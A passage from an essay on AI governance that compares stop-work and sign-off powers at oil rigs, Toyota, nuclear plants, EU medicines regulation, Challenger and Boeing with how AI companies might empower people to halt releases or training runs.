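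The heaviest criticism was of a separate part of the system, which requires firms to certify every year that thousands of less senior staff are fit for their jobs. Several of the 58 respondents to the consultation said that the certificate had become a formality, and the government intends to remove this requirement from the statute. Most respondents wanted less paperwork, but some warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far could leave risks without a clear owner. AI companies could learn from both complaints by asking only a few people to sign off, and only on specific things.

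### What makes a power to stop usable

| System | Who can stop work or refuse to sign | What justifies it | How others can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil rigs | Anyone on board | Imminent danger | Management chooses who decides on the restart |
| Toyota | Any worker on the line | Any problem | Managers can discourage people from pulling the cord |
| US nuclear plants | Licensed operators | Limits in the licence, or their own judgment | Owners can argue for delaying an inspection |
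| EU medicines | The Qualified Person | No proof that the batch meets its specification | The company can hire someone else |
| Challenger | Nobody among the engineers, who could only advise | A temperature limit proposed that evening | Managers overruled them and found another signer |
| Boeing | Staff who act for the FAA | Failure to meet aviation standards | Managers can influence pay and job security |

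People most readily use powers that they can invoke with little argument. A Toyota worker can pull the cord over any problem, and a nuclear operator can point to a time limit. The Thiokol engineers had good reasons for their advice but no established limit to cite, so they had to persuade their customer.

People also stop work more readily when little is lost by it. The water crews gave up a job and went to the next one, and a Toyota line often keeps running after a worker signals a problem. Small losses can't be the only explanation, since nuclear operators shut down reactors even though a shutdown can cost a plant around a million dollars a day. Where stopping is expensive, the decision needs to be made by people whose bonuses don't depend on continuing.

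Independence from commercial managers matters most when the problem is known and people disagree about what to do, as at Thiokol and Boeing. It would have helped less on the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew misread the test. The missing safeguard there was a requirement to get an expert's opinion. Toyota's team leaders are clearly responsible for responding, which fits the lesson of the bystander experiments.

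These lessons come from a few cases, most of them famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often a clear trigger or an independent officer prevents a disaster.

### Whether these rules would suit AI companies

David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who wants AI companies to copy the care taken at nuclear plants, compares a failure of AI alignment to a meltdown. He believes a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown, according to Engadget.

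His comparison arguably suits mature technologies better than AI. Engineers have known for decades how hot a reactor can safely get, but nobody knows which test result makes an AI model too dangerous to release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Strict rules could make a company stop for the wrong reasons, or keep it using today's tests, which were designed for models that are already out of date.

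The objection is valid for thresholds for dangerous abilities, but not for every rule. Whether a monitor is on is a matter of fact, even in a young industry. A company could now adopt the nuclear industry's practice of listing required equipment, and leave harder judgments about a model's abilities to a slower process with more discussion.

The same study offers some support for borrowing other industries' rules about who decides. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every point would score 75% for risk governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. One explanation it suggests is that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while some methods for measuring AI risk do not exist yet. It also points out that older industries improved by learning from accidents. That is a poor plan if the first AI accident could be global or irreversible, so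 the AI industry's immaturity is then a reason for more caution.

A halt at an AI company can also do far more harm than a halt on one section of a car factory. Withdrawing a popular model could disrupt hospitals, businesses and government offices that rely on it, and stopping a training run leaves very expensive computers idle. An agent that loses its connection halfway through a task might leave a customer's system worse off than before. Toyota solved a similar problem by stopping work between tasks, and AI companies could design their agents to do the same unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

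A software company can often switch users to an older model within minutes, whereas an airline can't move passengers to another aircraft during a flight. Such a partial halt would be less disruptive than a full one, and closer to handing over a repair job. It works only if the company has arranged in advance to keep the older model ready and has checked that it is safe.

AI also has few professional licences. A reactor operator or a Qualified Person can tell an impatient manager that the regulator would end her career if she gave in, but an AI safety officer usually cannot. Licences would be hard to introduce soon, because experts would first have to agree on what to examine, and the answer might change before the first candidates qualified. A licence also would not guarantee protection from pressure, since Boeing's staff had official authority and still felt pressured.

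The British approach needs less agreement about the science, because a company must say who is responsible and regulators then judge what that person did. But it relies on regulators having the power to investigate firms and ban executives, and well-established rules to judge them by. American AI laws provide much less of either. Several firms also told the British government that individual accountability deters candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies would recruit.
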